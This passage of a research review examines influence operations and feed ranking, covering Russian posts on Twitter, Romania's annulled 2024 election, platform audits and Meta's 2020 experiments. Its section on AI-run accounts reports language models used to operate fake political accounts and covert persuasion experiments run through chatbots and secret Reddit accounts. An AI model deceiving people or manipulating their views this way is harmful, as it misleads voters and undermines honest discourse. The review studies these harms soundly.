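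An estimated 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post on Twitter, but 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' timelines contained an average of about four Russian posts a day (the median was zero), compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

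Respondents saw most of the posts because ordinary users had retweeted them, not because respondents followed the Russian accounts. By election day, retweets made up 75 to 80% of the exposure. This fits the earlier evidence that hostile material can spread through sharing tools with little amplification from ranking.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in their votes. They estimated that exposure lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Because only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, even a gain of 0.78 points among them would have moved the national margin by about a third of a point, counting each switched vote twice. To win, Clinton would have needed states that Trump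 took by more than 0.7 points, so it looks unlikely that exposure through Twitter decided the election.

The concentration of exposure also weakens the study. One per cent of 1,496 people is 15, so estimates based on the number of posts depend heavily on a handful of respondents. The heavily exposed were mostly committed Republicans, who could not have moved much further towards Trump. The results are much less informative about whether the agency discouraged African-Americans from voting, and they do not cover Facebook, Instagram or the emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked.

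Eady and colleagues could not assign exposure at random, and they knew which posts each person could have seen but not which ones they read. They also relied on Twitter to identify the Russian accounts. They suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked and so making them doubt their elections.

### Romania's annulled election

That kind of doubt had larger consequences in Romania. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right independent who had campaigned heavily on TikTok, won the first round of the presidential election. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. The court cited the opaque use of digital technology and artificial intelligence in the campaign, and interference by "state actors", according to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s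 Political Crisis*. It did not name the state, but other Romanian authorities named Russia.

According to the investigative news site VSquare, declassified intelligence files alleged that some 25,000 TikTok accounts promoting Georgescu had become very active two weeks before the vote. *Why Romania’s election was annulled and what happens next* explains that nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had been largely dormant since. Paid influencers and groups of real supporters, organised on other apps, reportedly also took part. EDMO (2025), a European network of disinformation researchers, concluded that likes, comments and shares had raised Georgescu's reach because TikTok's For You feed prioritises them. VIGINUM (2025), the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, also described artificial promotion on TikTok and the manipulation of influencers.

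TikTok's statements are hard to reconcile. In a 2025 report it disclosed a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that had tried to promote Georgescu and the far-right party AUR with large numbers of comments. But according to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*, US House Republicans published TikTok documents in February 2026 in which the company told the authorities it had seen no evidence of the alleged 25,000-account network.

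Both statements could be true, because a business that sells comments to anybody is different from a network that a campaign or a foreign state controls. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) dates the larger network to December 2024, after the first round, but that may be when TikTok caught it rather than when it started.

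The use of false accounts to promote Georgescu is well established, but the evidence about who paid for them is weaker. VSquare reported that prosecutors had formally accused his main backer of buying votes, but that nobody had yet proved the Russian role suggested in the intelligence files. It is also unclear how much the false engagement added to his audience, because real supporters and paid influencers were promoting him at the same time, and many viewers presumably liked his videos. Even if purchased comments led TikTok's software to show a video to a million Romanians, those viewers still decided for themselves how to vote.

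TikTok's records could settle part of this, since they should show when each video's audience grew and which accounts had responded by then. In December 2024, the European Commission began investigating whether TikTok had properly managed the risks to the election, and it could fine the company up to 6% of its global turnover. The Commission was still requesting data in October 2026, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

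The delay has allowed both sides to accuse each other. Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026) reported that in September Nathalie Loiseau, chair of the European Parliament's special committee on protecting democracy, urged the Commission to publish its findings on platforms. In November AUR accused the Commission of helping to censor campaign messages in 2024, according to Mediafax's *AUR acuză Comisia Europeană de implicare în cenzurarea mesajelor electorale din România* (2026).

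### Accounts run by AI

The Russian agency and Myanmar's army had to pay people to write their posts. Language models can do much of that work, and a single operator can use them to run many accounts that each write differently. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that groups of AI agents could maintain consistent false identities, adapt to replies and create a false impression of consensus. The paper bases this forecast on what such systems can do and does not measure their effect on opinion.

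In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used its Claude models to run more than 100 fake accounts for political clients. The operation used the models to write posts and to choose when each account would comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral.

Experiments give more reason for concern about persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. Their draft paper reported that the accounts succeeded three to six times as often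 as human commenters. The forum's moderators objected that nobody had consented to the experiment, and the researchers gave up plans to publish. In both cases the audience had agreed to consider an argument, which few people do while scrolling through a feed.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that agreement. They built a chatbot service and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

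Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everybody $1,500 a month, the hidden argument shifted opinion by about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by about 21 points.

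Much of the problem was that the hidden arguments often didn't reach people. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to the hidden arguments never encountered one, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Adjusting for this roughly doubled the estimate, to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The typical hidden argument also had only about 54 words on the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings received over twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded.

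The comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because participants answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, while many of the hidden arguments were weeks old. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for such arguments within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099, although the researchers warn against treating it as causal. The experiment covered one policy, the participants knew they were in a study, and the instructions were deliberately restrained. Even so, users rated the service as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

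A chatbot has to wait for the user to mention money or jobs, but a false account in a feed can post at any time, and a ranking system may show the post to people who never asked about the subject. A group of accounts can also make an unpopular view look common, which one chatbot can't. But people give a passing post much less attention than a conversation. Velez and colleagues therefore give a good reason not to forecast election results from survey experiments, but they didn't test the warning about false consensus.

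### What takedown records leave out

Platforms publish takedown reports listing the networks they have found and removed. TikTok, for example, says it removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024. Readers can't tell from the count alone whether there was a lot of manipulation or TikTok was good at finding it. Crime figures can likewise rise because the police make more arrests.

The records also over-represent clumsy operations, because a network that reuses its wording or payment details is easier to catch. If careful operators reach more people, the weak results in takedown reports understate what manipulation can do. But operations can also escape notice because hardly anybody saw them. Meta removed 658 Facebook accounts aimed at Romanians in early 2025 and said that most of their comments had got no response from real users. The Senate Intelligence Committee acknowledged that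 its own inquiry had relied largely on the companies to identify Russian activity, and that nobody knew the full scope of that activity.

Outside researchers could once check some of this themselves. Eady and colleagues needed to download posts from every account their respondents followed, and to have Twitter's list of Russian accounts. In 2023 Twitter ended free access for academics and began charging tens of thousands of dollars a month for large collections. It also let its programme of releasing data about state-backed networks lapse after Elon Musk bought the company. In August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement is open to approved academics and non-profit researchers, but not to most newsrooms.

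Outside monitors can still find accounts that impersonate politicians, because an account using a politician's name and photograph will turn up in a search. In the five weeks before Romania repeated its election in May 2025, Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* identified 323 TikTok accounts impersonating candidates or parties. It is much harder for monitors to connect 27,217 commenters to one seller of fake engagement, because TikTok holds the technical records that link such accounts.

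## Audits of what spreads and what ranking adds

Researchers outside the companies can count what users share and record what a platform shows volunteers, though they can't see account records. Counting shares is easier, and the best-known findings about false news and political anger come from it. Finding out what ranking adds requires an audit, which records what a platform's algorithm shows without changing the platform.

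### False news

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, traced about 126,000 chains of retweets by about 3 million people on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Each chain began with a tweet of a claim that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after the researchers accounted for how active the original poster was and how many followers they had. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

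Novelty probably explains part of the gap, though the researchers did not claim to have proved it. The false claims were less similar to what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and the replies expressed more surprise and disgust. Bots did not explain the gap, because automated accounts sped up true and false claims equally. Famous accounts did not explain it either, since the people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers.

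Fact-checkers investigate claims that look doubtful, so the true claims in this sample are mostly rumours that turned out to be right. The researchers got similar results from a second sample, which students had checked, but it also consisted of rumours rather than everyday news. This helps to reconcile the study with Li and Gao's finding that low-credibility tweets got fewer views, because Li and Gao included ordinary news from reliable publishers, many of which have huge followings.

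Vosoughi and colleagues had also reported that false news travelled in longer chains from person to person. In 2021, Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data and found that the differences in shape almost vanished when they compared true and false chains of the same size. False claims produced more large chains, and large chains tend to be long whatever they contain. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) quotes their conclusion that the two differ "primarily in the basic infectiousness of their spreading process", meaning that people were more likely to pass on a false claim. The same paper adds that they need not have believed it, because people also pass on gossip for its social value.

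Twitter's timeline was chronological for most of the period, so these results are mainly about what people do with a retweet button.

### Moral and hostile words

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*, examined 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "kill" and "compassion". Each additional word of this kind was associated with 20% more retweets, so a tweet with four of them would get about twice as many as a tweet with none. The association was stronger within liberal and conservative networks than between them.

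Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, repeated the analysis on six other collections of tweets, about subjects such as Brexit and COVID-19. The pattern appeared in two of them. They could add the original study's controls only for those two, and the pattern then remained in one. They also tested an absurd alternative, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet. These letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections. In tweets about #MeToo, each additional X, Y or Z was associated with a 13% increase in sharing.

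Burton and colleagues argued that a huge collection of tweets will contain many correlations, and that researchers can make some of them appear or vanish by choosing which accounts, outliers and controls to include. The correlation with the letter Z was an example of this, not evidence that the letter attracts readers.

The original team replied with more data in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). In 849,266 new messages, each moral-emotional word went with a 15% increase in sharing. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave an increase of 12%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 19%. This is good evidence that moral-emotional words and sharing usually go together, though less strongly than the first paper suggested. It doesn't settle whether the words cause the sharing, because angry words cluster around dramatic events,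 and people might share news of those events however it was worded. Pooling more studies with the same problem doesn't remove it.

Hostility towards political opponents is more strongly associated with sharing. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news organisations and members of Congress. Posts about the other side were shared about twice as often as posts about the author's own side, and each word referring to the other side raised the odds of a share by 67%. These were professional accounts, so the figures may not apply to ordinary users.

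None of this work isolates the effect of ranking. A post's share count depends on how many people saw it and how willing they were to share it. If one post gets 100 shares from 10,000 viewers and another gets 20 from 1,000, the first has five times as many shares, but its viewers were half as likely to share it. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* explains that without view counts, researchers can't separate people's willingness to engage with a post from their exposure to it. On a platform that ranks its feed, a high share count may partly reflect how widely the software showed the post.

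### Twitter's chronological control group

The most direct way to separate what ranking adds from what spreads without it is to compare people with and without ranking. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) did this in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, with data they had because several of them worked for the company. They compared the randomly chosen 1% of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological timeline, nearly 2 million active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked one.

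The study covered tweets by 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. A user counted as having seen a tweet if at least half of it stayed on their screen for half a second. The researchers calculated how much more likely users with ranked timelines were to see at least one tweet from a given party than users without ranking. A result of 0% means ranking makes no difference, and 100% means it doubles the party's reach.

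Every major party reached more people with ranking, which was possible because the ranked timeline also showed tweets from accounts that users did not follow. In six of the seven countries, the main party of the right gained more than the main party of the left, while in Germany there was no clear difference. Canada's Conservatives gained 167% and its Liberals 43%. In Britain, the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. Being in government did not explain the pattern, since the Canadian Conservatives were in opposition and the British Conservatives were in power.

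When the researchers compared individual politicians instead of parties, the right's advantage disappeared. Both results can be true because politicians share readers. Suppose two politicians from the same party reach the same 100 people without ranking, and ranking doubles each one's audience to 200. If it adds the same 100 people to both, the party's reach rises from 100 to 200. If it adds a different 100 to each, the party reaches 300. Each politician gains 100 readers either way, but the party gains twice as many in the second case.

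Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to what many critics expected. The results for news outlets depended on which of two American organisations' ratings the researchers used, those of AllSides or Ad Fontes Media. Under AllSides' ratings, ranking favoured partisan outlets on both sides over those in the centre, and the right slightly more than the left. Under Ad Fontes' ratings, partisan outlets on the left gained 10.5%, less than most other groups.

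Ranking also affected the control group indirectly. Its members had chronological timelines, but they followed people with ranked ones, who retweeted what the algorithm had shown them. Huszár and colleagues therefore think that they probably underestimated the influence of ranking.

### Angrier tweets, and whether users wanted them

Huszár and colleagues counted who gained an audience, but did not ask readers what the tweets were like or whether they welcomed them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked readers both questions, without Twitter's help. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants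 then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each.

Ranked tweets expressed more anger than chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Anger was already common among political tweets in chronological timelines, and ranking increased it moderately, from 52% of those tweets to 62%. The share expressing hostility to the other side rose from 38% to 46%. A language model that rated the same tweets gave similar results, so the readers' own politics probably did not cause the difference.

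Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spend more time on the ranked timeline. But participants in Milli and colleagues' study wanted to see the tweets it selected only slightly more than those in the chronological timeline (0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted to see the political tweets it selected less (0.18 standard deviations lower). Milli and colleagues thus measured on a real platform the conflict between stated and revealed preferences that Kleinberg and his co-authors modelled.

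Political opponents wrote 16% of the political tweets in the ranked timeline, compared with 11% in the chronological one. Readers therefore saw more opinions from the other side, as Zuckerberg had predicted in 2012, but they felt worse about the people who held those opinions after reading the ranked tweets.

Milli and colleagues also tried re-sorting each person's 20 or so tweets by how much the person wanted to see them. The re-sorted tweets were less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the improvement came from removing opponents' tweets and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile ones, they greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more of their own side. This result is promising, but the pool of tweets was very small, and a platform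 has thousands to choose from. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Which accounts gained

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used Milli and colleagues' data to see whose tweets ranking had promoted. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Ranking made right-leaning accounts more visible to both groups, consistent with what Twitter's researchers had found three years earlier.

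Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter in October 2022, gained the most from ranking. His tweets appeared in the chronological timelines of 94 of the 376 participants and the ranked timelines of 179. Accounts that Musk replied to or retweeted also gained, as did accounts that posted more agitating material. Once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for these differences and for which accounts Twitter had verified, the advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared.

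So the software may have rewarded a style of posting and a connection to the owner, rather than political views. A left-leaning politician who posts calmly is at the same disadvantage either way. The explanation matters more when choosing a remedy, because a rule requiring political balance would leave the reward for agitation in place.

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) recorded the timelines of 463 volunteers in France and compared them with everything the accounts they followed published. Ranking amplified emotional tweets and toxic ones, such as insults and threats, and showed fewer neutral tweets.

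Ranking also helped accounts with few followers. Tweets from accounts with fewer than 576 followers got about twice their proportional share of space, while those from accounts with more than 110,000 lost about 10%. The accounts that tweeted least gained the most. In this respect, ranking served the promise of a voice for everyone better than a chronological feed, which favours whoever posts most often. Even so, the volunteers' timelines became more unequal overall. More than 70% of the tweets they saw from accounts they followed came from the most visible tenth of those accounts.

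### Users' values and X's feed

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared users' feeds with their personal values, which are more durable than a reaction to one tweet. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, asked about their values, and used a browser extension to collect both their For You feeds and posts from the accounts they followed. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed 19 values from a standard psychological scheme, including tradition, caring and protecting nature.

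The researchers then correlated people's ranking of the values with the order in which the values appeared in posts. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation. For posts by the accounts people followed, the average was 0.30, so users had chosen accounts that broadly suited them. For the values that X's ranking promoted among those posts, the average was −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a repeat study, the Democrats' figure was again clearly negative, at −0.20, but the Republicans' was slightly positive.

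X's ranking favoured posts about tradition, following rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for all people. The researchers estimated these tendencies from everybody's feeds together, so the findings don't show that X knows what individual users hate. People in most countries rank caring among their most important values, so a feed that demotes it will conflict with many users' values even if the software has learned nothing about them individually.

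Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41), but their replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Because Twitter's 2023 formula gave replies far more weight than likes, Democrats who argue with conservative posts may see more of them. Bier's account of ragebait supports the idea, but the study's own evidence for it is thin. The extension recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which implies about 65 replies. The researchers say an experiment is still needed to test the explanation.

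A person who values tradition may still prefer to read about football. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) avoids this difficulty by letting participants choose the values they wanted in their feeds and re-sorting real posts accordingly. The new order did not correlate with X's. This suggests that engagement is a poor guide to the feed people would design, though not that X's feed works against its users. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds matched to users' values could become echo chambers, much as Milli and colleagues' re-sorted timelines lost tweets from the other side.

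### YouTube's "rabbit hole"

All these audits concern one platform, where users follow accounts and researchers can switch to a chronological feed for comparison. YouTube has no obvious equivalent to that feed, and studies that measured its recommendations in different ways reached different conclusions.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci popularised the worry that YouTube leads viewers towards extreme videos in a 2018 newspaper column, after noticing that the site followed videos of Donald Trump's rallies with white supremacist ones. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2020) collected more than 330,000 videos from 349 channels and found that many people who commented on white nationalist videos had earlier commented on milder ones. They also used software to follow YouTube's recommendations. It could reach the most extreme channels through recommended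 channels but not through recommended videos.

A crawl like this shows which routes are available but not how many people take them. The software had no viewing history, so it did not receive the recommendations that a real person would get. A record of comments also cannot show why someone moved from one channel to another, since they might have followed a recommendation or a link from a friend.

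In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) studied the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They found that far-right videos had a small, committed audience that often arrived from outside YouTube, and they found no sign that recommendations were systematically leading people to such videos. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded both viewing and recommendations through a browser extension that 1,181 Americans used in 2020. Viewing of extremist channels was concentrated among people who already expressed strong resentment towards women or racial minorities, and many of these viewers subscribed to the channels. Non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations for them.

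In 2024 Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined automated accounts with real people's viewing histories, a method Efstratiou and colleagues describe as using "counterfactual bots". One bot watched what a real person watched, while another started with the same history but then followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people did, especially when those people watched a lot of partisan material.

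The later work is more convincing about typical users because it observed real viewing, though a rare route through recommendations can still matter to the few people who take it. The later work also doesn't rule out that the early warnings were right about an earlier period. YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, so Chen's team measured a system that the company had already changed in response to criticism. Subscriptions are also an imperfect sign of independent choice. Milli and colleagues note that people tend to follow accounts that a ranking has already shown them, so a recommendation in 2017 could have led to a subscription that still existed in 2020.

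### Test accounts on TikTok

TikTok's For You feed selects almost everything users see, which makes test accounts more informative there than on YouTube. For *Deadly by Design* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened eight accounts as 13-year-olds in four English-speaking countries. Its researchers recorded each account's first half hour, lingering on and liking videos about body image and mental health. One account received a video about suicide within 2.6 minutes. Accounts with "loseweight" in their names received 12 times as many videos about self-harm and suicide as the others. TikTok replied that the test accounts' behaviour did not reflect how real people use the app.

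Amnesty International's *Driven into Darkness* (2023) used automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds. After five or six hours, almost half of the videos shown to accounts that signalled an interest in mental health were about mental health and potentially harmful. That was about ten times the share shown to accounts that signalled no such interest.

TikTok's objection is fair as far as it concerns averages, since eight accounts that like every sad video can't show how many teenagers see such a feed. But a depressed teenager may well linger on sad videos, and the test accounts show how the software responds to that behavior. The tests are weaker at classifying videos, because a video about recovering from an eating disorder and one that encourages starvation are both about body image. YouTube's critics used automated accounts to support a claim about where ordinary viewers end up, which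 required evidence about ordinary viewers. The method is better suited to the TikTok claim, which concerns a vulnerable minority, though somebody would still need records from real teenagers to learn how large that minority is.

In the largest published audit of this kind, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) completed 323 week-long runs with automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. On the first day, most accounts watched up to 400 videos favouring one party. Over the next six days, they watched the videos TikTok recommended, more than 280,000 in all.

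Ibrahim and colleagues found that TikTok accounts which had watched Republican videos received about 11.5% more material favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. The main difference was in videos attacking the viewer's own party. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw. Likes, views and follower counts could not explain the imbalance. The researchers could classify only the 23% of videos with an English transcript, and they do not claim to know the cause. It might be TikTok's rules, a larger supply of anti-Democratic videos, or some signal they couldn't observe.

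### Averages and heavy viewers

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argue that journalists and politicians overstate how much false and inflammatory material the average person sees. They say exposure is low for most people and concentrated in a small group who often look for it, and that critics blame algorithms for much of what users seek out themselves. The YouTube panels fit this account, as does the evidence that Russian posts on Twitter mostly reached a small group of users.

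A low average can hide a serious problem, however. If 1% of a platform's 50 million users see 200 hateful videos a month and nobody else sees any, the average is only two a month, even though half a million people see nearly seven a day. Budak and her co-authors draw a similar conclusion, and want platforms held to account for the heaviest exposure instead of the average. Most of the evidence, as they also point out, comes from the United States and Western Europe, and nobody has comparable records for Myanmar in 2017.

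Their argument does not contradict Milli and colleagues, who measured content that is milder and much more common than misinformation or extremism, such as politicians sneering at the other party. Almost everyone who follows politics sees plenty of it. Ranking can make ordinary political feeds angrier even if it has little to do with who watches white nationalist videos.

### The choice of baseline

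The audits disagree partly because they compared ranked feeds with different things.

| Audit | Baseline | What the comparison can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Chronological timelines of other users | A new order and added posts from strangers |
| Milli and colleagues | The same user's ten newest tweets from followed accounts | A new order and added posts from strangers |
| Bouchaud and colleagues | All tweets by followed accounts over two weeks | Which followed accounts and tweets gain |
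| Epstein and colleagues | Posts in the same user's Following feed | Which followed accounts' posts gain |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Accounts that first watched the other party's videos | A difference between the parties |

If a platform shows an angry stranger's post to someone who follows only calm accounts, Milli and colleagues would count the post as an effect of ranking, but Epstein and colleagues' comparison would leave it out. Strangers supplied about 37% of the tweets in the French volunteers' timelines, so this choice can change the estimate of ranking's effect. Among the tweets shown to left-wing volunteers, far-right ones were about four times as common in those from strangers as in those from accounts the volunteers followed. Huszár and colleagues found that far-right parties gained less from ranking than moderate ones, but they studied elected politicians in 2020, when the platform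 had a different owner, so both results may be correct.

People adapt their posts to ranking, so ranking also affects what appears in a chronological feed. An audit that compares ranked and chronological feeds on one afternoon will miss this effect because it is present in both.

Audits measure what a platform shows, and test accounts like those used on TikTok can't reveal whether it changes people's opinions. Milli and colleagues came closest to measuring an effect on people when they asked participants how they felt about their political opponents after each tweet. The ranked tweets made those feelings worse by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect may have been brief. To find out whether months of such tweets change how people see their opponents, researchers need to alter people's feeds and question them later.

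## Randomised experiments that changed people's feeds

The most reliable way to find out how a feed affects people is to assign them to different feeds at random. The groups are then alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the feed. Between 2020 and early 2025, researchers did this with tens of thousands of Americans on Facebook, Instagram, X, Bluesky and Reddit.

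Most of these experiments measured affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually asked participants to rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). A Democrat who gives Democrats 75 and Republicans 25 has a gap of 50. The researchers also report many effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

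### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta let outside academics test changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds around the 2020 US presidential election. Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team jointly with Talia Stroud, from the University of Texas at Austin. For three months from 24 September 2020, the researchers altered the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) lists the three changes they tested: a chronological feed, a feed without reshared posts, and a feed with fewer posts from like-minded sources.

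Meta could not block publication, and the academics took no money from the company. Michael Wagner, a professor the project asked to assess its independence, called the studies rigorous. But he also said that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers" (quoted in Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and liked and shared less, than those who kept the default feed. On Facebook they saw almost half as much uncivil content, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. They also saw more posts about politics and more from moderate friends. After three months, the two groups did not differ measurably in affective polarisation, how far apart they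 stood on political issues, what they knew about the election or whether they voted.

The second experiment hid every reshared post from one group of Facebook users. The company's data scientists had blamed reshares for much of the misinformation and hostility in people's feeds, and staff had argued over this remedy for years. Iyer reports that feeds without reshares contained less political news and less material from untrustworthy sources. The control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and the group without reshares spent 64% more. Removing reshares therefore cut people's time on Facebook by about 5%, but it did not change polarisation.

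People whose feeds had no reshares knew less about the news. Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, treats this as the experiment's only significant effect on what people knew or thought, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the effect appeared among the participants but not clearly in an estimate weighted to represent all of Facebook's American users. Still, resharing spreads ordinary news as well as rumours, so removing reshares affects both.

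Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the popular idea that people become polarised because they hear only from their own side. They ranked posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower for about half of 23,377 users. A typical person in the control group saw 143 like-minded posts out of 267 a day, compared with 92 out of 255 in the group whose feeds were changed. Posts from the opposing side increased from 21% to 28% of the feed, and posts from sources with no clear leaning increased from 26% to 36%. People whose feeds were changed also became more likely to respond to the like-minded posts they still saw.

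Nyhan and colleagues detected no change in any of their eight main measures of political attitudes, which included affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them.

Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months may have been too short, the platforms had existed for many years, and people also get political information elsewhere. Posts about politics made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, so even a large change to the feed altered only a small part of that user's political reading. For ethical reasons, Nyhan's team only reduced like-minded content, and they noted that increasing it might polarise people more than reducing it calms them.

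### Meta's emergency measures

The comparison between ranked and chronological feeds had a problem that Guess and colleagues did not report. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that around the election, Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its ranking, which it called "break-glass" measures, to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The group with the ordinary ranked feed therefore got an unusual version of it for part of the study.

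Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi's team found that the share of views going to news from untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% between election day and early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and the emergency measures may have caused some of that difference.

As a rough estimate of the emergency measures' effect, suppose 10% of posts in the chronological feed came from untrustworthy sources, and so 5.9% in the ranked feed. If the measures had cut the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 7.8% without them, which is 22% lower than in the chronological feed rather than 41%. This correction is probably too large, because the measures were in place for only a little over half of the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. In normal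 times, the ranked feed probably still showed less of this material than the chronological one, but the difference may have been considerably smaller.

According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the original authors replied that they had compared the chronological feed only with the ranking Facebook used during the study. They stood by their conclusions and noted that they had warned in their paper that a different ranking might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Wagner agreed that the company had announced them publicly but said the researchers had not discussed them much.

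The reply is a good defence of the estimate but a weaker defence of how people used it. The study concluded that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of rising polarisation, which readers could easily take as a statement about Facebook's usual feed. In the other two experiments, both groups presumably had the emergency measures, so comparing them is fair. But their results also come from a period when Facebook was working unusually hard to keep the feed calm.

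Other critics object to how much the academics relied on Meta. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that findings are hard to replicate when they depend on a company's own software to classify posts as political, uncivil or untrustworthy. Later experimenters avoided this problem by working independently of the platforms.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

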